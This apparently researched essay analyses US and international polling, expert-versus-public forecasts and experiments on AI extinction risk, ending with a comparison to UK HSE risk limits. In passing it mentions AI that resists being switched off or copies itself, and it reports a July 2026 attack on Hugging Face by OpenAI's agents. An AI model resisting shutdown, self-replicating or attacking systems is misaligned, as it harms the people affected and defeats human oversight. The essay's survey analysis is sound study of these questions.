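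The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette ran a more recent poll of 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it.

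Support for restrictions is higher when the question includes a condition that sounds sensible. *AI Principles* reports that in February 2026, 69% of 1,004 likely voters agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that someone can control it. Both items asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements that sound responsible. Still, a quarter of the voters in the February poll were not sure about the prohibition, a large share for a question that is so easy to agree with.

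One item in that poll mentions self-improvement by name. In *AI Principles* (2026), 62% strongly agreed and 14% somewhat agreed that nobody should design AI that can copy itself, "autonomously self-improve", prevent people from switching it off or control weapons of mass destruction. Because the item combines these abilities, someone who has never thought about self-improving AI could agree just because they don't want AI to control such weapons. The result therefore provides almost no information about what the public thinks of recursive self-improvement.

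To find that out, a pollster would need to describe AI that does the research used to build its successor, give the case for it as well as the dangers, and offer several options between a ban and no rules. Respondents would also need a way to say they had no opinion.

Quinnipiac and AP-NORC, which were not promoting a policy, also found considerable public caution about AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. But most of the figures on support for prohibiting superintelligence come from questions that campaigners or consultants wrote.

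### Worried about extinction, voting on something else

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

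That leaves about 2% who did both, barely more than the 1.6% (27% of the 6%) one would expect if the two answers were unrelated. Voters who think AI will probably kill everyone therefore seem hardly any more likely than others to treat it as a priority. Most of the 6% who ranked AI highly did not think extinction likely, so they presumably had other reasons, such as jobs.

Voters who don't place AI among their top two issues may still care about it, since someone could rank it third, behind food prices and health care. People may also ignore a danger that they feel unable to affect. Fortune quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota who brought up the film *Terminator* and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

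Distance in time is a less convincing explanation, because 49% of adults in the Future of Life Institute's survey expected superhuman AI within five years. Some of them may not connect that prediction with their own lives, which is roughly Jain's view. Voters in The Argument's poll opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

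Rethink Priorities found a similar gap in 2023. In daily life, 72% of respondents worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. Worry was more closely related to expecting net harm from AI than to expecting extinction. When asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

All these surveys introduced the idea of AI catastrophe before measuring people's reaction to it. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) instead began with a general question about how people felt about AI. Between 23 March and 3 April 2026, the firm had 1,087 adults speak their answers into a microphone. The largest group, 33%, were concerned but had mixed feelings. Their most common worries were a lack of regulation, lost jobs, and misinformation and deepfakes. The closest the answers came to runaway AI was a remark by a few people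 that even the builders of AI don't seem to feel in control.

Later in the interview, Slingshot quoted Elon Musk's claim that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads. Many people took the warning seriously, although most didn't trust Musk to manage the danger. Few people had raised this fear without prompting. The interviews took place before the July attack on Hugging Face and the calls for a slowdown in September, so people might raise it more often now.

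Written comments suggest that multiple-choice questions also miss how strongly some people feel. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that dozens of respondents to its survey left negative comments and very few left positive ones. One father wrote that ChatGPT had persuaded his teenage daughter to hate her family. The institute did not formally sort the comments, and people who write them are probably angrier than average. Still, the father's complaint is about a product that already exists, so reassurance about superintelligence would not answer it.

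AI may become a bigger political issue through the economy. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI was quickly gaining importance among voters, who saw it as a risk to the economy and society. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's poll with Jain, worried that it would take a crisis to make AI a priority. Jain compared the issue to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling.

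### Who people trust

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Another 3% had a lot. In the Politico poll, only 26% dismissed these leaders' warnings as advertising, and about half thought the leaders believed what they were saying. People can distrust the leaders and still think they are sincere, because an executive who thinks a product might kill everyone, and keeps building it, gives people a good reason for distrust.

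Much of the public apparently wants rules for AI but doubts the government's ability to regulate it. In a Quinnipiac poll, 91% said it was important for the country to establish guardrails. The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 59% who had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

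When the Future of Life Institute asked the public who should decide how advanced AI develops, international scientific organisations came first and national government agencies a very close second. Technology companies came fourth, according to the institute's full report.

Distrust of both parties also makes it hard for the issue of AI to swing an election, though Mousicos suggested before the November midterms that fears about AI could affect who won control of Congress. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI, but many of those who disapproved would have voted against his party anyway.

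### Has the public become more worried?

Americans have grown more negative about AI since 2025, returning to about where they were in 2023. In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

Young adults are the exception. The share of people aged 18 to 29 who see more harm than good in AI rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. In the last year, their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, and the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%.

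Most of the increase in Quinnipiac's polls came before the summer's Hugging Face attack and executives' warnings. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. In September, after those events, the figure was 53%.

Answers to the question about speed show a similar pattern. Pew's 63% in February and AP-NORC's 64% in September are nearly the same, and YouGov (2026) got 71% in May. The September headlines therefore don't seem to have made people noticeably gloomier about AI in general. They might still have made people more afraid of extinction, but none of these pollsters asked the same extinction question before and after the summer.

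The best evidence on whether opinion is changing comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because the centre interviewed mostly the same people twice. It surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

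However, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in those four months. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 7 to 17 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. This fits Jain's view that people respond to what they can see, since a nearby data centre is a visible building that uses a lot of electricity, while "the impact of AI on the US" is abstract. Local opposition could therefore slow the race even if hardly anyone votes on superintelligence.

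Many people changed their answers even though the averages stayed stable. The correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that nobody had moved relative to anyone else. Some of that movement is noise from people choosing "somewhat" one month and "very" another. But many people probably haven't settled on a view, which is another reason to expect a major accident or a good campaign to move opinion quickly.

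Polls differ on which age group is most worried about AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to affect the country negatively, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. The AI Policy Institute found almost the reverse: 73% of the oldest voters were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. It surveyed only likely voters and asked about their concern rather than the effects they expected, but neither difference obviously explains such a large reversal, so claims about a generation gap deserve some suspicion.

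### Opinion outside the United States

People in many other countries are more enthusiastic. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review, summarises an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. Fifty-nine percent thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, and 52% also said that these products made them nervous.

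North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous than people in Southeast Asia. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half of respondents there were nervous. Nervousness rose most in India, by 14 points in a year. In China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80% expected AI to profoundly change their lives within three to five years, so their optimism doesn't come from thinking AI is unimportant.

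These questions were about products and services, so the answers are weak evidence of how people in Jakarta or Berlin feel about superintelligence. Online surveys can also over-represent younger, more urban and better-educated people in emerging economies, as Stanford HAI notes about another study. The enthusiasm in some countries may partly reflect the views of city-dwellers who use AI at work.

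Still, if the Chinese public is as keen on AI as it appears, American politicians face more public pressure to slow AI development than China's leaders do. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54% and a high of 81% in Singapore.

People in other countries share some of those doubts. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively. The medians were lower for the two countries where most of the leading AI companies are based, at 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

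## Why experts and the public differ: comparisons and experiments

A poll of the public and a separate survey of experts can disagree just because their questions differ. A few studies avoid this by putting the same questions to both groups. In these studies, the public predicts slower progress and fewer disasters than experts do, but a smaller share of the public thinks AI will do good overall.

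### The same questions for both groups

LEAP allows the most direct comparison, because experts, superforecasters and members of the public all answer the same questions. These results come from Waves 8 and 9, between April and June 2026:

| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Chance of a major AI harm event by 2050 | 35% | 62% | 70% |
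| AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-level scale | 7.25 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
| Expect a good overall effect on the US over 20 years | 42% | 57.5% | 69.8% |
| Expect AI to make people better at solving problems | 49% | 73% | 70% |
| Expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 67% | 68% | 51% |

The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters most often expected a major AI harm event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. An event counts as major if AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage.

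On the scale of impact, credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. The average member of the public therefore expects AI to matter somewhat more than credit cards, while the average expert expects it to matter slightly more than electricity. The gap is growing, because the public's average rose by 0.07 in the nine months before Wave 8, about a third as much as the experts', according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

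LEAP's first three waves, in 2025, had already shown the same pattern across many subjects. The public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of cases and more in 21%, and the remaining 8% were too close to call. Experts expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US rideshare trips by the end of 2030, while the public expected 12%. Experts also expected people to use generative AI during 18% of working hours in 2030, while the public expected 10%.

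The Forecasting Research Institute says that its public group of about 1,400 consists largely of especially engaged participants in earlier research, whose answers it reweights to represent the country. Reweighting can correct for having too many graduates, but not for having too many people who enjoy forecasting.

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has a better sample of the public. It compares 5,410 randomly recruited adults with 1,013 AI experts, surveyed between August and October 2024. Among the adults, 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts, and 51% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts.

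Similar shares of experts gave positive answers in the two studies (56% and 57.5%), but the public's shares were far apart (17% and 42%). Timing probably doesn't explain the difference, since other polls found Americans no more positive about AI in 2026 than in 2024 or 2025. The engaged volunteers in LEAP's public group probably account for much of it, and the two studies may also have offered different answer choices. The public is less positive about AI than experts are in both studies, but the gap could be anywhere from 15 to 39 points.

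### What knowledge can explain

Differences in knowledge are a good explanation for why the public expects slower AI progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament both did substantially better than a comparison group of educated members of the public on questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The experts and superforecasters still underestimated AI progress. Since the public usually expects even less progress, its forecasts are probably further off.

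Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest that one reason is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly repeated doublings add up. But the public's forecasts in LEAP imply growth that is slower than even linear growth. In April 2026 the time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the public's median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours. If the horizon kept adding hours at that rate, it would reach eight hours in 2029, but the public's median date for eight hours was 2037.

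The typical member of the public therefore seems to have expected progress to slow drastically soon after the survey. The experts' forecasts also imply a slowdown, though a milder one. They expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and a straight line from there would reach eight hours before the end of 2028, but their median date was 2030. METR's result from May already suggested that AI would reach eight hours in early 2027, even at the older pace of progress, so the public's date looks about ten years too late.

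Differences in knowledge explain much less of why the public likes AI less than experts do. Experts expect both more benefit and more harm from AI, including more major harm events. If the public adopted their forecasts, it would have more reason both to look forward to AI and to fear it.

The explanation fails most clearly for jobs. People who expect less capable AI should expect it to replace fewer workers, yet 64% of the adults in the Pew survey thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. But only 33% of the public expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62% of the experts, which fits the experts' higher hopes for self-driving vehicles. So the public knows less about which jobs are exposed but is more pessimistic about jobs in general, and this pessimism must have another source.

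### Trust and personal gain

Experts distrust AI companies and government regulation of AI almost as much as the public does, so distrust can't account for the 39-point gap between the two groups over whether AI will be good for the country. Pew Research Center found that 59% of the public and 55% of experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Similarly, 62% of the public and 53% of experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts worried more about too little regulation than about too much.

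Expected personal benefit is a more promising explanation. Among the experts, 76% thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, and 43% of the public expected it to harm them. The gap between experts and the public was larger on this question than on AI's effect on the country.

The two groups also tend to agree about dangers that both face. Sixty-six percent of the public and 70% of experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. Only about one in ten people in each group expected AI to be good for elections. The groups disagreed much more about job loss, which AI researchers have less reason to fear than cashiers do. It highly concerned 56% of the public but 25% of experts.

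The public was also much more worried than experts about losing human connection (57% against 37%), which doesn't fit this explanation, because experts presumably need human connection as much as anyone else. However, the two groups gave nearly the same answer to LEAP's similar question about relationships.

It is also hard to tell which belief comes first. People may think AI is good for the country because they expect to profit from it, or they may expect to share in the benefits because they think it is good for the country. To separate these explanations, a pollster could compare experts whose income depends on AI with equally knowledgeable people whose income doesn't.

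A stake in the AI industry may affect whether people approve of AI without much affecting how fast they think it will advance. In the closest available comparison, from the Pew survey, 39% of experts in private companies had little or no confidence that companies would use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of those in universities. LEAP compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs on each question about progress. It found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, while chance alone would produce about 5%.

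### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic studied why the public and experts disagree about other technologies. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he describes research in which people rated hazards on qualities such as how new, controllable and deadly they were. Many of these ratings were correlated, and two factors accounted for most of the variation. The first, dread, is high for hazards that people can't control, that could kill many at once, and that benefit some people while endangering others. The second, unfamiliarity, is high for hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to do harm.

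The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people considered it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed the expected number of deaths much more closely. In one study, college students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

AI seems to have nearly every quality on Slovic's list. It is new and hard to inspect, a few companies decide how much risk to take, and the worst case is that everyone dies. The theory would also explain why so many Americans support safety rules for a technology that most of them don't expect to change the world much.

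The comparisons don't strongly support dread as an explanation for why the public and experts differ. If dread made the public see more danger, the public would give higher chances of disaster than experts do, but LEAP found the reverse. Experts in the Pew survey wanted more regulation almost as often as the public did. When Slingshot Strategies let people describe their feelings about AI in their own words, they mostly talked about weak regulation, lost jobs and misinformation, which are ordinary political complaints.

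A defender of the theory could reply that Slovic asked how risky a hazard was, not how probable an accident was. Dread might make a danger feel worse without making it seem more likely. This is plausible, but it remains a guess because none of the surveys compared here asked both experts and the public to rate AI on Slovic's scales.

### Worry without a high probability

The difference between worrying about an outcome and thinking it probable explains an apparent contradiction in the polls. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. A few months earlier, the median member of LEAP's public group gave only a 35% chance that AI would cause even 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050.

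Human extinction before 2050 would also count as a major harm event, so the typical member of LEAP's public group must put its chance below 35%, and probably far below. Quinnipiac interviewed different people, but if their estimates were roughly similar, most of those who said they were concerned did not think extinction was likely.

Most experts expect both a major harm event and a good overall effect. These answers are compatible, because one question concerns a single bad event and the other concerns the balance of good and bad. Cars kill more than a million people a year worldwide, yet most people would say that cars have done more good than harm. The public expects less harm and less good than the experts do, and the difference is evidently larger for the good.

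### Who becomes an expert

Pew counted people as experts if they had published or presented at one of 21 AI conferences and said their work related to AI. People seldom build a career in a technology they expect to do harm, so a sample like this is probably more favourable to AI than equally knowledgeable people in general.

The low response rate may also have skewed the sample of experts. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025) reports that researchers emailed 7,933 people and got 1,013 usable replies, about one in eight. The first invitations produced so few replies that Pew waited for the autumn term, rewrote the emails and added a $25 gift card. Nobody knows whether the people who didn't take part were more pessimistic about AI than those who did.

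The effect of the sample's make-up is easier to estimate for gender. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect. The overall figure was 56%, so about three-quarters of the respondents must have been men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, which would narrow the 39-point gap between experts and the public by only 6 or 7 points.

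Selection can also make experts too pessimistic. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that someone who worries excessively about catastrophes in general is more likely to become an expert on them. In the 2022 tournament, people who were more worried about AI also tended to give higher chances of unrelated disasters, which suggests that temperament affected their forecasts. People who study catastrophes also get little corrective feedback, because those catastrophes almost never happen.

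A good understanding of AI might lead someone to expect disasters from it, but would give them no obvious reason to be gloomy about everything else, so the pessimists' general gloom is fair evidence of bias. But the optimists could equally have been too cheerful about everything. These were also specialists in risk, whereas Pew surveyed mostly people who build, apply or study AI. Whether experts seem calmer or more frightened than the public therefore depends a good deal on which kind of expert is surveyed.

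### An evening at Harvard

Surveys like these can't show whether hearing the arguments would change people's minds. Kestin and Soares tried to find out by surveying the audience of a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens everyone's life. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then interviewed him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Another 13 minutes of audience questions followed.

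In surveys before and after, people chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints.

That makes the effect sound larger than it was. Because the answers were ranges 20 points wide, the median can move by 20 points when a few people near the middle change their answers. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Of the other 35, 29 moved up and six moved down.

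How much people moved depended on how familiar they already were with the arguments, by their own account:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were two people, so there is no good evidence that the talk made experts less worried. It probably made little difference to them. The groups had also started with similar estimates, so in this audience, people who knew the arguments well were about as worried beforehand as those who didn't.

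The audience was far from typical, since its members had chosen to come to hear about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Ninety-three percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

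The study also had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the pressure people feel to agree with a speaker they have just heard. Anonymous voting reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. The survey immediately followed the event, and people may have returned to their old views within a week.

The researchers were not neutral either. Soares was the speaker whose persuasiveness the study measured, and he leads an organisation that wants people to take this danger more seriously, while Kestin ran the conversation. They acknowledge the main limitations in their paper, including that there was one speaker with one perspective, but it would be better if someone who had no part in the event repeated the study.

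The most useful follow-up would be to repeat the evening with a sceptic on stage. If newcomers then lowered their estimates just as readily, the Harvard result would mean mainly that people who haven't thought about a subject tend to follow whoever explains it to them. This is a serious possibility because the attendees who had known only a little became much more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour of hearing mostly from one side.

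### Do stories of extinction distract from present harms?

If talk of extinction can raise people's fears, it might also distract them from harm that AI is already doing. A *Nature* editorial made this complaint in 2023 and called for discussion of actual risks instead. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this passage from the editorial: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

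Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Two experiments used only American participants, and half the participants in the third were British. The researchers randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the news each group read would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

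Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, repeated the main measures from the first two. These are the effects of reading about existential risk, compared with reading nothing:

| Rating | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
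| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the result in the first row held up in both experiments. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck alone. They therefore adjusted their results for the number of tests. After the adjustment, reading about extinction still clearly made participants rate AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

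The −0.42 result is the best evidence for distraction, but it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment, and in the larger third experiment the change was slight and in the opposite direction. If anything, the headlines made people a little more worried about AI of every kind. The paper's title is firmer than its mixed results justify, but experiments with this many participants would almost certainly have detected a strong distraction effect on individuals.

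Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and present harms as more likely. This was true even of those who had just read about extinction. Participants rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally, which is strange if they took the question literally, since human extinction would have a greater impact than biased software. Perhaps they gave any serious harm a high score without comparing it with others.

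The experiments don't address another version of the complaint, which is about regulators' limited resources. A person can worry about two problems at once, but a regulator that assigns inspectors to one has fewer for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can obscure well-documented harms. Researchers would need to examine budgets, staff and laws to test this, because surveys of the public don't measure them.

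Even then, it would be hard to show that talk of extinction was responsible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint into steps and questions each one. For example, investment in AI and the prominence of technology executives both grew alongside warnings of extinction, but the success of ChatGPT could have caused all three. Still, according to the paper, executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from present harms. A warning can also distract if it is very abstract, covers only systems that don't exist yet and explicitly plays down present problems. That description seems to fit some warnings, but not the 2026 proposals for outside evaluators and incident reports, which would help with both kinds of harm.

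Campaigners may still have a practical reason to put present harms first. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that messages centred on extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. Citing message tests, they say concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. This need not conflict with the Harvard result, because an hour-long talk can raise a willing listener's estimate of the danger even if a sentence about extinction in an advertisement has no effect on someone who wasn't already interested.

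### Eight weeks of debate

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt in April and May 2023 to bring people's estimates closer together by giving them better information. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and had them read, forecast and argue for eight weeks. The worried group were all specialists, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were specialists.

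| Median chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap between the sceptics' and the worried group's forecasts shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group lowered its forecasts. Many participants said the debate wasn't why they had changed their forecasts. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so laziness and misunderstanding don't explain why they still disagreed.

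The sceptics and the worried group both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. So they mostly disagreed about timing. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

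The two groups reached those dates from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so a claim that humanity will suddenly end needs very strong evidence. The worried group thought of how many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, and expected something similar to happen to people when AI becomes much more capable than they are. The worried group was also more willing to rely on a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in a real system.

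The institute had participants look for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change the most minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. If they predicted their own reactions correctly, the two sides will still be far apart in 2030, whatever happens before then.

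In the discussion under the institute's summary, one reader suggested that the worried group had to rely on theory because it was predicting something unprecedented, whereas sceptics could cite the historical record. A critic replied that this was probably the explanation, but that the result still counted against the worried group. The critic argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so one that fails to persuade intelligent people with excellent forecasting records probably isn't good enough.

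The critic has a point about the argument's persuasiveness but puts too much weight on the superforecasters' records, which come from short-range questions. Despite those records, superforecasters underestimated AI progress. The worried group has a weakness too, since its members came through a network of people who already took the danger seriously. The institute chose the 22 participants because they disagreed so strongly, so the study also can't show how people with moderate views would respond to the same eight weeks.

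The sceptics said what would change their minds, and new evidence has appeared since 2023. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is much closer to the real-world demonstration they wanted than anything available during the debate. Asking the same 22 people again would be an easy way to learn whether such evidence does change their minds.

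## How much worry would these probabilities justify?

Estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe differ more than a hundredfold, but people can decide that a risk is too high without knowing its exact probability. Safety regulators do this for chemical plants and nuclear power stations, and some publish the level of risk they consider too high.

### What regulators allow

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), considers a risk unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year (*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, 2001). An activity that dangerous has to stop, whatever its benefits, unless someone can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. HSE calls a risk below 1 in a million a year "broadly acceptable" and seldom asks for further precautions. Between those limits, people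 may tolerate the risk for the activity's benefits, but whoever creates it must keep reducing it until the next precaution would cost far more than it was worth.

For comparison, a person's chance of dying from any cause is about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. The risk from electricity is about 1 in a million.

HSE defined these three regions in 1992 for nuclear power stations, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, and they remain central to how Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) makes decisions. The nuclear document, which the ONR publishes, warns that the same limits don't suit every industry, and HSE describes its figures as guidelines to use with common sense. They are still a useful test for AI because HSE chose them long before the current argument about superintelligence, so neither side could have picked them to suit its case.

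*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI with aviation, where failures that would bring down an aircraft should happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. AI has no equivalent limits. Frontier developers mostly set capability thresholds, which trigger precautions when a model can do certain things, without stating how likely harm is or how bad it would be. Many also consider "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to a baseline, but they choose different baselines. If each company compares its new model with the riskiest one already on sale, every release can appear to add almost no risk while the total risk keeps rising. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major jurisdiction has publicly set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI.

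### Comparing the forecasts with the limits

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert in LEAP's Wave 9 gave a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2050. A person picked at random would therefore have at least a 5% × 10% = 0.5% chance of dying in one. Spread over the roughly 24.5 years from the survey to the end of 2050, that is about 2 in 10,000 a year. With slow progress, the estimated chance of a catastrophe is 1%, and each person's risk is about 0.4 in 10,000 a year.

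| AI progress | Yearly risk if the forecasts are right | Yearly risk if they are ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 2 in 10,000 (unacceptable) | 0.2 in 10,000 (tolerable) |
| Slow | 0.4 in 10,000 (tolerable) | 0.04 in 10,000 (tolerable) |

The risk with rapid progress is twice HSE's upper limit. If the forecasts are ten times too high, that risk falls well below the limit, but even the lowest figure in the table is four times the broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million. The forecast for rapid progress would have to be about 200 times too high for the risk to be that low, and the forecast for slow progress about 40 times too high.

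The calculation assumes that a catastrophe kills exactly 10% of people, although the forecasts also cover worse disasters, including extinction. If the average catastrophe killed half of humanity, every figure would be five times higher and the slow case would exceed the limit too. The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to die, that the danger is the same every year, and that the deaths are additional to ordinary ones. About 4% of people die in any five years, so if forecasters counted those deaths towards the 10%, the figures would be up to 40% lower. The most doubtful assumption is that the median expert's answer is the true probability.

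The overall risk also depends on how likely rapid progress is. If the slow and rapid scenarios were the only possibilities, the risk would pass 1 in 10,000 once the chance of rapid progress exceeded about 36%. LEAP never asked experts for that chance directly. Experts have tended to underestimate AI progress, so a figure above 36% is easy to defend. A lower figure is also easy to defend, and the overall risk is probably near HSE's limit.

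The risk is far above the broadly acceptable level even on much more sceptical forecasts. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Because extinction would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying this way would average about 0.5 in 10,000 a year, nearly fifty times the broadly acceptable level.

HSE has a separate test for accidents that kill many people at once, based on a group of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames whose risk ministers judged barely tolerable. Under this test, an accident killing 50 or more people at a single site is intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. LEAP's forecasts imply that the chance of a disaster killing more than 800 million people is about 1 in 500 a year with rapid progress, or 1 in 2,500 with slow progress. HSE warns that its test applies directly only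 to major industrial installations, and the world's AI industry is not a single site. Still, it is hard to see why people should tolerate a far larger disaster at a higher frequency.

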